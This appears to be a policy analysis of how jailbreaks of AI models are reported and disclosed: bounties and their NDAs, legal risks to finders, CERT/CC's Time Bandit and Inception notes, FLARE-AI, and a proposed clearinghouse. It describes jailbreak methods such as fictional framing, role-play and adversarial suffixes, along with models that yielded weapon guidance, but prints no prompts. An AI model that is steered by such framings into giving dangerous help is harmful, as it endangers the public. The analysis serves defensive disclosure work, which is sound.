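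That last point seems to weaken Google's case the most. A thumbs-down flags one harmful answer, but a developer needs to know the technique that produced it. Google is right that the metadata is useful, but it could collect the same details through a form that also lets the finder explain the technique.

### The unanswered report to SpaceXAI

SpaceXAI directs reports of model issues to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper sent the October 2025 report there and got only an automated reply. Its screenshots included redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction.

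Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that such silence may have a legal motive as well as a practical one. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits can deter developers from documenting their models' risks. If someone later used a model to cause harm, the victims could use those records to show that the developer knew of the danger and was negligent. A developer that never engages with a report creates fewer such records.

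They cite OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 as evidence that developers worry about liability. OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm caused by frontier AI. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI withdrew its support after a public backlash.

The argument explains why a company would avoid opening a reporting channel better than it explains why one would ignore an email it had already received. Barton-Cooper has a copy of that email and SpaceXAI's automated reply, so a plaintiff could still show that the company received the warning. Ignoring the warning might look worse in court than investigating it. The evidence about SB 3444 also concerns a different company. An understaffed or disorganised safety team would explain the silence just as well, and one unanswered email isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

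Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that they have needed personal contacts at developers to draw attention to their findings. A hobbyist without such contacts could only have emailed the developer about the same jailbreak.

### A survey of 12 reporting systems

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI. They chose the most prominently discussed systems, so the sample doesn't represent every company with a model. Four belong to developers (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google). Three belong to the security coordinators CERT/CC, CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) and MITRE (a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government). The other five belong to three public databases of AI failures (AVID, AIID and AIAAIC), Mozilla's AI bounty platform 0DIN, and the OECD, whose reporting framework some governments use internally.

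Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously: Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and AIID's. Nine provide a way to make the flaw public, and eight have some process for sharing reports with other organisations.

The eight include Anthropic, Google and one of OpenAI's two forms, although there is little sign that developers share reports with their rivals.

The situation for jailbreaks is also worse than the totals suggest. Anthropic's form and OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd are for security flaws, and Google's bounty excludes jailbreaks. Of the four developer forms, only OpenAI's "Report Content" form is meant for harmful answers, and it offers no anonymity, no sharing and no route to publication. Anthropic has since closed the disclosure programme that Longpre and colleagues examined, and now sends its users to the bug bounty, where jailbreaks are out of scope.

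The forms differ in length. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has seven fields, four of them compulsory, while MITRE's has 53 and CISA's requires at least 18. In consultations with 49 experts, Longpre and colleagues found that people who file reports want short forms, while recipients want enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The forms also classify flaws in incompatible ways. For example, AIAAIC and the OECD each developed their own list of harms, so a finder can't simply copy answers from one form to the next.

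Recipients said they urgently need to know whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, but only CERT/CC and Google ask. The others' omission is serious for jailbreaks because publication can raise the severity grade under the draft CJS scale.

Better terms only help finders who know a reporting channel exists. Many of the AI researchers interviewed did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had such channels, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE.

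### The dispute over NDAs

The two bounties for biological jailbreaks offer the clearest route to a developer's safety team, and both require an NDA. Participants in Anthropic's programme may reveal that it exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to reveal any jailbreak ("even resolved ones"), the test questions, details of the safeguards and models, or the names of other participants. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

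Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main objection is that these NDAs may bind a finder permanently, even after the flaw is fixed, whereas an ordinary embargo lasts a few months and lets the finder warn other affected parties privately. Permanent secrecy prevents governments and the public from learning how often outsiders break the safeguards or how fast the developers respond.

They also object that the NDAs may stop a finder from warning other companies. Suppose a tester in Anthropic's bounty finds a jailbreak that also works on a rival's model. The NDA forbids disclosing it outside the programme, but Anthropic promises in its bug bounty policy never to restrict reports of similar vulnerabilities in other companies' services. The tester could argue that the rival's model has a separate flaw and that the promise covers it. However, that policy excludes jailbreaks, and the NDA the tester signed has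 no such exception. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position legally ambiguous, and few people will want to pay for a legal dispute to settle it.

Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when it may not pay them. Hacker News users similarly complained that if OpenAI rejects a submission to its GPT-5.5 bounty, the finder has no recourse and still can't discuss it.

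The developers have published little to justify these terms. Anthropic says its NDA is meant to protect the programme's confidentiality, and OpenAI gave no reason in its July announcement.

The most important consideration is the danger of the material a successful tester obtains. To win, the tester has to get a model to give detailed answers to questions about biological weapons. Those answers could be dangerous even after the developer fixes the jailbreak, and the prompt could be dangerous until then. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication could cause serious harm.

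A jailbreak may also be worth keeping secret after it is fixed. Fixes are partial, so a few changes may make the prompt work again, and the original may still work on another company's model. The test questions lose their value if they leak, because testers could prepare for those questions alone. A description of the classifiers would help anyone trying to get past them.

These are good reasons to keep prompts, harmful answers, test questions and the design of the safeguards secret, but much weaker reasons to conceal that somebody found a universal jailbreak in March and the developer took four months to fix it. OpenAI's inclusion of all "communications" is especially hard to justify on safety grounds, because it covers the company's own replies. The danger of publication also doesn't justify preventing a private warning to another developer whose model has the same weakness, and if anything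 is a reason to send one.

Anthropic's terms are also one-sided. The company may store, share or publish anything participants submit, indefinitely and with no further obligation to them, but participants need its consent to describe their own work. It may grant that consent readily. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no example of a refusal, so the harm they describe is one that the contracts make possible.

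They propose narrower NDAs that would still cover harmful answers and full prompts. Finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could inform governments and other affected developers at any time. Barton-Cooper's own evaluation shows that a general description is practical, since it gives success rates for 23 models without revealing the template. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say many finders choose to post the whole prompt on X. Even the strictest developer would surely prefer a general description to that, though it might give attackers a hint.

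They also ask for year-round programmes instead of windows of a month or two. Both companies had largely met this demand for biology by July, but the terms on secrecy have changed much less.

### Legal risks for the finder

Testing for jailbreaks usually breaks a developer's terms of service, and the most likely consequence is a closed account. A developer monitoring its accounts can't easily distinguish a researcher who asks for weapon instructions from a criminal who does the same. A researcher without an account can't continue the work or check whether a fix holds. In principle, the developer could also sue for breach of contract.

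Computer misuse law is a smaller risk, but a more frightening one because it carries criminal penalties. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't exceed their access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Someone who types a jailbreak into a service they have an account for would probably benefit from that reading. The argument is weaker for someone who opens a new account after the developer bans them.

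A 2022 Justice Department policy also directs federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as testing for a security flaw or vulnerability, and a prosecutor could dispute whether a model that gives dangerous advice has one. Developers strengthen the prosecutor's argument when they classify jailbreaks as content problems and exclude them from security programmes. The policy does not prevent private lawsuits.

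Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Longpre and colleagues note that the US Copyright Office's exemptions give researchers limited room to test protected systems. In 2024 the Office declined to recommend a further exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models, mainly because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from terms of service and account bans rather than section 1201. If the Office is right, people who find jailbreaks have less to fear from copyright law than from those terms and bans, which an exemption would not have changed.

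Evidence of a jailbreak can itself be illegal. Possessing or sending child sexual abuse material can be a crime whatever the motive, and the law may cover synthetic images too. A finder who attaches such an image to a report as proof may therefore commit an offence. Of the 12 systems surveyed by Longpre and colleagues, only AIID's gave guidance on this.

### What safe harbors cover

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks developers to promise two protections for good-faith safety research. The legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue people for such research, and the technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend their accounts for it. Because criminals would also claim to be researchers to keep their accounts, the paper proposes that independent bodies such as universities vouch for researchers in advance, or that banned researchers get a fair way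 to appeal.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* offers a legal safe harbor, in which the company promises not to take legal action against people who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to find and disclose vulnerabilities in accordance with the policy. The policy has no technical safe harbor, which would be a promise to leave their accounts open.

Even the legal promise may not cover jailbreaks. The policy excludes adversarial testing of models but welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email. A finder could reasonably take that invitation as permission to look for them, but the safe harbor applies to research done in accordance with the policy, and Anthropic alone decides what that means. Anthropic could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that extends the promise to people who report jailbreaks by email.

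One of the policy's conditions also fits jailbreaks badly. Researchers must not exploit a flaw beyond the minimum needed to prove that it exists. This is sensible for software flaws, where one harmless demonstration is usually enough. But to prove that a jailbreak is universal, researchers have to get the model to answer many harmful requests. If they follow the rule strictly, they can show only a narrow jailbreak, which the company will probably take less seriously.

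In January 2026 HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounties, published a standard safe harbor for AI research. It is closer to the 2024 proposal than a traditional security policy is. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, give it a limited exemption from conflicting terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party makes a claim. The exemption matters most to people who test for jailbreaks, because their work inevitably breaks those terms.

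A standard safe harbor text protects finders only if the company adopts it. In HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bug bounty from May 2026, the fields for HackerOne's AI safe harbor and its general safe harbor are both empty, although the disclosure programme that the bounty replaced had the general one. A finder therefore can't rely on HackerOne's wording there. Anthropic still has its own safe harbor text, and the empty fields don't prove that it rejected either of HackerOne's.

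For now, people who have joined a private bounty have the clearest permission to test. Anthropic gives them a special version of its model for authorised testing, so they have much less reason to fear a ban, and in exchange they sign the NDA. An independent finder is free to publish but has weaker protection. Each company's safe harbor also covers only its own models, so someone who tries the same jailbreak on models from five developers would need a safe harbor from each.

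## When one jailbreak affects many companies

A finder whose jailbreak works on models from seven companies has to identify all seven, find someone at each who will read the report, and persuade every company to keep the jailbreak secret until the slowest has finished its fix. Each additional company makes this harder. Suppose each company independently has an 80% chance of finishing within 90 days. The chance that all seven finish is then 0.8^7, or about 21%. If each also has an independent 2% chance of leaking the jailbreak in that time, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^7, or about 13%. These percentages are made up, but other values would show the same pattern. A longer embargo gives slow companies more time to finish but also leaves more time for a leak.

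In ordinary software, a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, because attackers compare the new version with the old one and then look for the same mistake in other products. A developer that runs its model on its own computers gives attackers no patch to study, so a quiet change to its classifiers reveals much less. Announcing the fix is riskier, because once one company has publicly credited the finder and described the attack, anyone can try it on other companies' models.

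Those other models may stay vulnerable for a long time. Futurism reported in 2025 that computer scientists at Ben-Gurion University had found that a jailbreak technique more than seven months old still worked on many leading models. Early that year, according to SecurityWeek, the security company Kela used a well-known role-play attack to get past the safeguards of Qwen 2.5-VL, then a new model from Alibaba. Neither account makes clear whether anyone had warned the developers, so the attacks may have worked because nobody reported them or because the developers hadn't fixed the problem.

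### CERT/CC's procedure in two cases

CERT/CC takes much of this work off the finder. It receives a report, checks it, notifies the vendors, holds the embargo, collects the vendors' statements and publishes a note. In 2025 it published notes on two jailbreaks that the researcher Dave Kuszmar had taken through this procedure. The first, Time Bandit, concerned only ChatGPT, while the second, Inception, concerned eight services. Both rely broadly on fictional framing. (The Inception note also covers another jailbreak, reported by Jacob Liddle.)

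Kuszmar turned to CERT/CC only after other routes had not worked. Heise online's *ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI referred Kuszmar to the bounty platform Bugcrowd, and that US authorities including the FBI showed no interest. Another attempt, with the news site BleepingComputer, also failed. According to SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics*, the report then went through VINCE, CERT/CC's online platform for coordinating such cases. Only one company was involved, so CERT/CC mainly helped at this stage by getting OpenAI to respond.

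CERT/CC then checked the report. Its *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes reproducing Time Bandit several times in a row. ChatGPT removed the tester's prompt for violating its usage policies, then answered it anyway. This detail is useful to a developer because it suggests that one layer of protection had detected the request without stopping the model. The Inception note doesn't describe any comparable testing by CERT/CC. It states that almost identical wording worked on every service, but doesn't make clear who established this.

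The next step is to notify the vendors. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (the Inception note), published on 25 April 2025, gives the date each company heard about the problem.

| Company | Notified in 2025 | Days until publication | Recorded status for Inception | Published statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | None |
| Google | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | None |
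| Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | None |
| OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Not affected | Calls it a traditional jailbreak |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | Unknown | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | Unknown | None |

Microsoft is missing from the list of vendors, although the note counts its Copilot among the affected services. Copilot relied largely on OpenAI's models, so CERT/CC may have thought telling OpenAI was enough, or it may have contacted Microsoft without recording it. The entry for X is also odd, because xAI developed Grok. Even a professional coordinator handling a jailbreak has to decide whether to warn the company that trained the model, the company whose product people use, or both. Thousands of companies build products on these models, and nobody could notify them all in confidence.

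CERT/CC's disclosure policy sets a standard embargo of 45 days, whether or not the vendor has a fix. OpenAI was notified of Time Bandit on 16 December 2024, and CERT/CC published it exactly 45 days later, on 30 January 2025. For Inception, CERT/CC notified the companies at different times but kept a single publication date, so X had 17 days, about a third of the time OpenAI had. Giving X the full 45 days would have delayed the note by four weeks and left users of the other services uninformed for that time. Seventeen days may be enough for a partial fix, since Anthropic trained its classifier against Amazon's technique in under three weeks in 2026. But Anthropic was then trying to get two suspended models back online, and few reports will get that much attention.

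The vendors' statements were the weakest part of both cases. In the Inception note, CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and "altered services to prevent the jailbreak", but only DeepSeek's entry contains a statement. The others may have replied privately, but a reader can't tell which companies changed anything. Similarly, the Time Bandit note says OpenAI had mitigated the flaw and quotes a spokesperson thanking the finder, but OpenAI's entry lists its status as "Unknown" and has no statement. The entries may show only what vendors have filed through the platform.

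DeepSeek's entry is misleading in a different way. The note lists DeepSeek's service as vulnerable to Inception, but the vendor entry reads "Not Affected". DeepSeek had replied on 27 March that the model invented the supposed internal information in the example. It therefore considered the finding "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an architectural vulnerability, and promised to keep improving its protections. DeepSeek was classifying the finding, and its reply gives no reason to think the jailbreak failed on its model.

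The note also names services, such as ChatGPT and Claude, but not the affected model versions. This may have been the only practical choice for a jailbreak that worked on eight services, but it means nobody can use the note to check a particular model later. CERT/CC last revised the note on 29 April 2025, four days after publishing it.

On balance, CERT/CC did well at getting the warning out. One report from Kuszmar reached seven companies, and none of them could delay publication by staying silent. CERT/CC did much less to show the public which companies had fixed what.

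### What "resolved" means for a jailbreak

In late 2026 Kuszmar said in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that Inception still worked on Claude. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report on the article, Kuszmar and collaborators from Carnegie Mellon's CERT had described seven jailbreaks in July, two of which worked on Claude. He reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market listing, he tried Inception again, and exactly the same prompts worked. He complained that even the most basic blacklist would have stopped them, and that Anthropic had not answered his emails.

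Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied publicly by 5 December, the date of the Greek report, but that is too soon to infer much from its silence. For now, the only support for the claim is Kuszmar's word. To judge it, an outsider would need to know which Claude model and product Kuszmar used, how many attempts the jailbreak took and how harmful the answers were.

The last of these matters because Anthropic has disputed another jailbreak claim on that ground. SecurityWeek reports that the company examined a researcher's examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, which might explain the answers that came from another model. Anthropic's wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain "genuinely dangerous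 content". Anthropic could give a similar answer about Inception, but that would mean the company considered the jailbreak harmless, not that it had fixed it.

Bounty platforms use the word "resolved" more narrowly. On the Bugcrowd page for *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026), a report of a data leak in ChatGPT, the label means that OpenAI had "accepted and fixed" the vulnerability. The report received that label only after the platform had reopened it. People broadly agree on what it means to fix a data leak, but a jailbreak's finder might take "resolved" to mean that the whole technique has stopped working, while the developer means only that the reported wording has. If Kuszmar is right that the identical prompts worked, Inception was no longer fixed even in the developer's narrower sense.

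A developer acting in good faith can also wrongly mark a jailbreak as resolved because it tested too few times. If a jailbreak still works on one attempt in five, a developer that tries it five times will see only failures about 33% of the time (0.8^5) and close the report by mistake. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 5%, the developer needs to see the jailbreak fail 59 times in a row, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Running the prompt 59 times costs very little, so there is no good reason to stop at five.

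Some fixes work at first and then lapse. If the developer trained a model to refuse the attack, that refusal depends on the model's weights. The next model is trained separately, and it may well comply if the developer leaves the old attack out of its training. Retraining a classifier to block fewer harmless requests can also undo a fix, since it moves the boundary that had stopped the attack.

A fix may also cover only some of the ways people use a model. Longpre and colleagues point out that Claude comes in several families, versions and modes, and that people reach it through Anthropic's website, its interface for programmers, or other companies' products such as the code editor Cursor. Anthropic could have fixed Inception in one of these while Kuszmar tested another. That would explain their disagreement without either having lied, but some users would still have an unprotected model.

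Kuszmar's remark about a blacklist is partly right. Hardly any innocent user would type the same prompts word for word, so blocking the exact text would refuse almost no harmless requests. But it would do little against an attacker who changed a sentence. A better precaution is a regression test, in which the developer keeps every reported attack and reruns it, with variants, on each new model and after each change to a classifier. Instead of calling an attack "resolved", the developer could then report a result that outsiders can check, such as no successes in 60 attempts on a named model, through a named product, on a given date.

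### FLARE-AI

Kuszmar needed CERT/CC partly to avoid approaching every company separately. Longpre and colleagues, whose survey of 12 reporting systems found little sharing between developers, built FLARE-AI to reduce that work. It is an open-source form that turns one submission into a report for several recipients. A coalition of university researchers released it in July 2026.

Longpre and colleagues divide the process into eight steps. In the first, classification, the finder answers a few questions about the kind of problem, and the answers determine which further questions appear. Someone reporting a jailbreak doesn't have to fill in fields meant for an accident that has already hurt people. As a compromise between finders and recipients, only six of the 17 to 30 fields are compulsory. To test the form, the researchers had security specialists use it to report real flaws they had found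 earlier.

The result is a machine-readable report, with each piece of information in a standard field that software can process. A developer could use those fields to pass the report to the right team or find earlier reports about the same model. With free text, somebody has to read the whole report first. CERT/CC already publishes its notes in such a format, including its Inception note, so the idea is familiar in software security.

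The finder can send the report through FLARE-AI to several developers, coordinators and public databases in one submission, or download it and send it personally. FLARE-AI neither stores nor forwards a report sent personally. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the tool feeds vulnerability reports directly into CERT/CC's coordination process. This link is probably its most useful feature for a transferable jailbreak, because FLARE-AI doesn't itself negotiate an embargo or follow up with a company that doesn't reply.

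The form would have saved Kuszmar some typing, but it would not have determined who needed to know about Inception. A finder who has tried a jailbreak on three models will probably select three developers, even if it works on ten. Sending the full report to many recipients also gives more people the working prompt, and some recipients run public databases. If a jailbreak is dangerous, it would be sensible to give the databases a summary and share the prompt only with the developers and the coordinator.

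Longpre and colleagues worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the tool's design, and they say its routing partners have made real commitments. However, committing to receive reports is much weaker than committing to act on them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the project is at an early stage and depends on whether developers are willing to engage.

### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

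Developers can also warn each other without involving the finder. The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an agreement that lets its member companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about jailbreaks and ways to stop them. If the agreement works well, a finder who reports a transferable jailbreak to Anthropic is in effect reporting it to the other members too.

It is hard to say whether the agreement works well, because the Forum has not disclosed how much members use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave urge members to use it heavily and to publish figures on their use. The lack of evidence that developers pass on reports could mean that nobody uses the agreement or that members use it all the time in private. A yearly count of the jailbreaks shared, with the median delay between the first report and the warning to other members, would help show which is true without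 helping attackers.

The agreement also has limits that better figures wouldn't remove. CERT/CC notified seven companies about Inception, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave name only three of them as members. Their list is incomplete, but an industry body founded by four American companies is unlikely to pass a warning to DeepSeek. The finder has no part in the exchange, so they may never learn which companies received the warning or whether those companies fixed anything. A finder therefore has good reason to contact the other companies anyway, unless an NDA forbids it.

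### The proposal for a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to take over most of this work. Their clearinghouse would have four functions:

1. It would accept reports all year from users and outside researchers, after checking who they are.
2. It would grade every jailbreak on one rubric, written with input from the developers, and have outside specialists examine the most dangerous-looking answers.
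3. It would notify all the affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and help the developers share their fixes.
4. After the embargo it would help finders publish under their own names, pay them a bounty, and release statistics on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long each model's developer takes to fix them.

CNAS would give a similar role to government agencies. CERT/CC, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave take as their model, already performs parts of the first, third and fourth functions. Its Inception note called the jailbreaks "low severity on their own" without explaining the rating, and didn't report how long the fixes took. The second function is the largest addition, because judging whether a model has given real help with a chemical weapon requires a chemist, and most security coordinators don't employ one.

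The participating developers would fund the bounties, but the clearinghouse would also need money for salaries, specialists and secure computers, which could cost more than the bounties. If developers covered these costs too, the clearinghouse would depend on the companies whose failures it grades. The US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors CERT/CC. This arrangement avoids that conflict but makes a coordinator dependent on one government's budget. A mix of public money and compulsory fees from developers would be safer than either alone, though the fees would require a law.

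Developers could share the clearinghouse's cost through a subscription, perhaps in proportion to revenue. If each instead paid for every jailbreak that worked on its models, it would save money by denying that it was affected, and DeepSeek's entry in the Inception note suggests how easily a company can do that. Some companies may refuse to subscribe. A clearinghouse that exists to protect the public would have to warn them anyway, even though they would then get the main benefit for free. Withholding the warning would leave their users exposed and make members' models only a little safer.

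### A store of working attacks

Criminals and hostile governments would also want to steal a clearinghouse's files, which would contain current jailbreaks for many models, graded by severity, some with the harmful answers attached. Because a prompt is only text, a thief or a dishonest employee could copy the best ones in seconds. Old entries would remain valuable too, since fixes are partial.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave address part of this by proposing to check the identity of people who submit reports, bind them with narrower NDAs, and keep shared data for training classifiers on secure systems. Identity checks would keep some impostors out of the clearinghouse, but people who can read others' submissions are a greater danger. The shared training data is especially risky because it would be a large collection of attacks that several companies want to use at once.

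The clearinghouse could avoid some of the danger by destroying harmful answers once a specialist has graded them, keeping only the grade and the reasons for it. It could also store the prompts on computers with no internet connection and let each company see only the attacks that work on its own models. Instead of receiving the whole dataset for training, companies could submit a classifier for the clearinghouse to test, though this would be slower and they might not want to hand over their classifiers.

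The prompts themselves are harder to give up, because someone has to keep the original attack and try it on each new model to find out whether an old fix has lapsed. If the clearinghouse had held Kuszmar's prompts, it could have rerun them on every release of Claude and quickly settled the dispute over "resolved". Deleting prompts after a fix makes a theft less harmful but prevents this kind of check. Keeping a small set of the most severe and most transferable jailbreaks for retesting, and deleting the rest, seems a reasonable compromise.

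### Why companies might stay out

Developers have several reasons not to join a clearinghouse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe that developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Confirming a universal jailbreak therefore does some damage to their reputation. Published fix times would let customers and journalists compare developers. Developers who fear lawsuits would have another reason to stay out, since the clearinghouse's records would be harder to dispute than a finder's copy of an unanswered email.

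The plan to notify governments may put companies off even more. After the Fable 5 suspension, a company may not want an outside body to tell the government about every serious jailbreak on the same day it tells the developer. Agreed criteria for when a government may act would make the arrangement much easier to accept.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave counter that members would hear about more weaknesses before anyone misused them, learn from each other's fixes and face fewer surprises in the press. They also cite Anthropic's earlier warning that without legitimate, well-paid channels, someone who finds a jailbreak may be tempted to sell it on the black market. These benefits are real, but a developer gets many of them from its own bounty, on terms it controls. Pressure from regulators or large customers will probably persuade developers more than these benefits will.

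A clearinghouse could begin without the developers' cooperation. CERT/CC published the Inception note although six of the seven companies it notified had no statement on record, so a coordinator doesn't need a vendor's consent to send a warning or set a date. It does need developers to fund bounties, share training data, and explain how their fixes work. The quickest way to start would be to add specialist graders and routine retesting to CERT/CC's existing procedure, with FLARE-AI as one channel for reports, and to negotiate funding and data sharing later.

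## How much to publish, and when

A coordinator can set the date a jailbreak becomes public, but the finder decides what the announcement contains. They might disclose only that the jailbreak exists, or might also publish the prompt and the model's full reply.

### Six levels of detail

| What the finder publishes | What defenders gain | What the public gains | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
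| Existence: someone has jailbroken a named model | A reason to look for the weakness | Knowledge that the safeguards can fail | Confidence that a search will pay off |
| Results by model | A baseline for judging later fixes | A comparison of how well companies protect their models | A list of the easiest targets |
| Component families | Kinds of attack to test and train against | A rough explanation of what went wrong | A narrower search |
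| Method | Enough to build variants and see whether a fix covers them | Claims that outside experts can check | Instructions that still take some skill to follow |
| Full prompt | An exact test case | Very little more | A working attack that takes no skill |
| Harmful outputs | Evidence of severity | Almost nothing | The dangerous information itself, with no need for a model |

A developer can get all of this if the finder sends it the prompt privately. Publication helps defenders the finder never contacted, such as smaller developers, academics and companies that build products on someone else's model.

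OpenAI itself published at the first level in its system card for GPT-5.6, released with the model on 9 July 2026. The card disclosed that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours, and that some kept the model working through long tasks. A company choosing a model would want to know this, while an attacker learns only that a skilled team with privileged access succeeded quickly.

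Recent experience in software suggests that even a vague hint can be dangerous. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough to find a security*, describes fixing a flaw in a web library for the programming language OCaml. About ten minutes after the proposed fix was posted for public review, strangers' machines were probing Madhavapeddy's website for the same flaw. Madhavapeddy had also told an AI agent roughly what kind of problem to look for, and it found several related flaws and wrote an exploit in under a minute. Madhavapeddy cites an earlier experiment by Richard Fang's group, in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of 15 known flaws (87%) when it had their public descriptions and only one (7%) when it didn't.

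In both cases the agent knew which software to attack and roughly what was wrong with it, so the hint was more like naming a component family than announcing that a flaw existed. Madhavapeddy's agent could also read the library's source code. Someone looking for a jailbreak of a closed model can only try prompts, and each attempt risks losing their account.

How much a hint helps an attacker also depends on the model. FAR.AI's random search broke Grok 4.5 very cheaply, so naming the right families saves an attacker little there. The same search found nothing on Claude Fable 5, so a good hint could help much more. Finders should therefore say less about their methods when the model is harder to break.

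### Full publication in 2023

In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues posted *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* with the method, the code and some working attack strings. They had found the strings by automated search on open-weight models, and many also worked on closed models. They told the companies behind the closed models about the attacks before publishing, and warned readers that some of the printed examples would probably stop working.

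"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" (2023) argued that its techniques were simple, that similar ones had already appeared, and that any determined team would have found them. The researchers judged the extra harm from publishing to be small for the time being, because handwritten jailbreaks were already spreading widely. They expected the risk to grow as people let models take more actions on their own, and hoped that publishing would make the danger clear.

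The advance warning had little visible effect at first. Willison (2023) tried one of the strings on ChatGPT on 27 July, the day the paper appeared, and it worked. Zou's group may have expected this, since they thought it unclear whether developers could ever fully patch the behaviour. If a full patch was impossible, a longer embargo would only have given developers time to build a better filter. Almost three years later, during the Fable 5 suspension, Willison still wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with this class of attack, though its newer classifiers looked relevant.

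Full publication was a reasonable choice in 2023, and it gave other researchers an attack to test their own defences against. But the claim that it did little extra harm depended on the models of the time being of little use to criminals. Someone who jailbreaks a 2026 model that can find unknown software flaws can't rely on the same argument.

### Results without the template

Barton-Cooper originally planned to open-source the code for generating training examples. That code contained the prompt that became the jailbreak, so releasing it would have given attackers most of a working template.

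Barton-Cooper began telling developers in September 2025 and published the evaluation at least ten months later. The published version gives results by model and names the component families, but doesn't explain how the template used them. Barton-Cooper sent the full prompt to the affected developers who could be reached, and offers an unredacted version to other affected developers and to AI safety institutes on request.

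Barton-Cooper's main reasons for publishing this much were that every component was already in the literature and that the results would help defenders and show the public that combinations of old techniques still worked. FAR.AI's audit had also set a precedent for this level of detail. Barton-Cooper was still unsure, partly because a table of vulnerable models shows attackers which ones to try, and thought an independent researcher shouldn't have to decide alone how much to publish.

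The first reason is weaker than it looks, because if known components become dangerous in combination, a list of the families in one successful combination is new information. But most of the models that the template beat easily were also easy to beat in other ways, and the newest Claude models resisted it completely. On balance the decision looks right, because the list probably gave attackers little that they couldn't have found easily, and the results exposed large differences between companies.

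The published excerpts of harmful answers are harder to defend, even though Barton-Cooper removed the quantities and procedures. A biologist at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed some of the answers from Gemini and Grok and found that some instructions were incomplete or scientifically wrong, but that the answers still contained extensive, actionable detail on subjects with a high risk of misuse. The public can learn more about severity from this assessment than from the excerpts, and attackers can't use the assessment.

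### Pliny's withheld technique

Pliny usually posts jailbreaks immediately, but on 24 July 2026 Pliny announced a universal technique and said it would stay private for a disclosure period.

By early December, it seems that nobody had published a description of the technique or any test results, and no developer had confirmed it. If Pliny meant the customary 90 days, the period ended on 22 October. A developer may have asked for more time, the technique may have stopped working, or it may never have worked as well as Pliny thought.

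Pliny has a long record of jailbreaks that other people could try, which makes the claim plausible, but the most recent comparable claim is a reason for caution. SecurityWeek reports that shortly after Fable 5 came out in June, Pliny posted screenshots and announced that the model had been "liberated", and Anthropic disputed what the examples showed. The July technique is still unconfirmed. Pliny could strengthen the claim without publishing anything dangerous by letting an independent tester such as AISI run the prompt and announce the success rate.

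Whether or not the technique is real, the announcement is interesting because a finder whose reputation rests on publishing immediately evidently thought the technique called for a delay.

### Whether attackers reuse what finders publish

Ordinary users certainly copy published jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues collected hundreds of shared prompts. There is less evidence that criminals and terrorists copy them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks, but they don't trace either case to a prompt that a researcher published. Still, a group that trains its members needs techniques that are easy to pass on, and templates are among the easiest.

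Software offers better evidence of reuse. Madhavapeddy mentions that somebody tried to exploit a flaw in the programming tool marimo nine hours after the public advisory, although no demonstration was available. Parts of a published attack can also be reused after a fix. PentesterLab's *Ruby gadgets, an AI-found Artifactory hack* (2026) recounts how the researcher Luke Jahnke published an attack on the language Ruby that chained together several existing pieces of code. The maintainers patched enough pieces to break that chain, and Jahnke built a new chain from the rest. Jailbreaks made from separate components could be rebuilt in the same way if a developer blocks only the published combination.

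Attackers also find flaws without help from publication. According to Madhavapeddy, the mean time to exploit in software is now minus seven days, so on average attackers start exploiting a flaw a week before it is patched. In 2018–19 they started about 63 days after the patch. This change makes publication look dangerous, but it also makes long embargoes look less useful, because secrecy protects people less when attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

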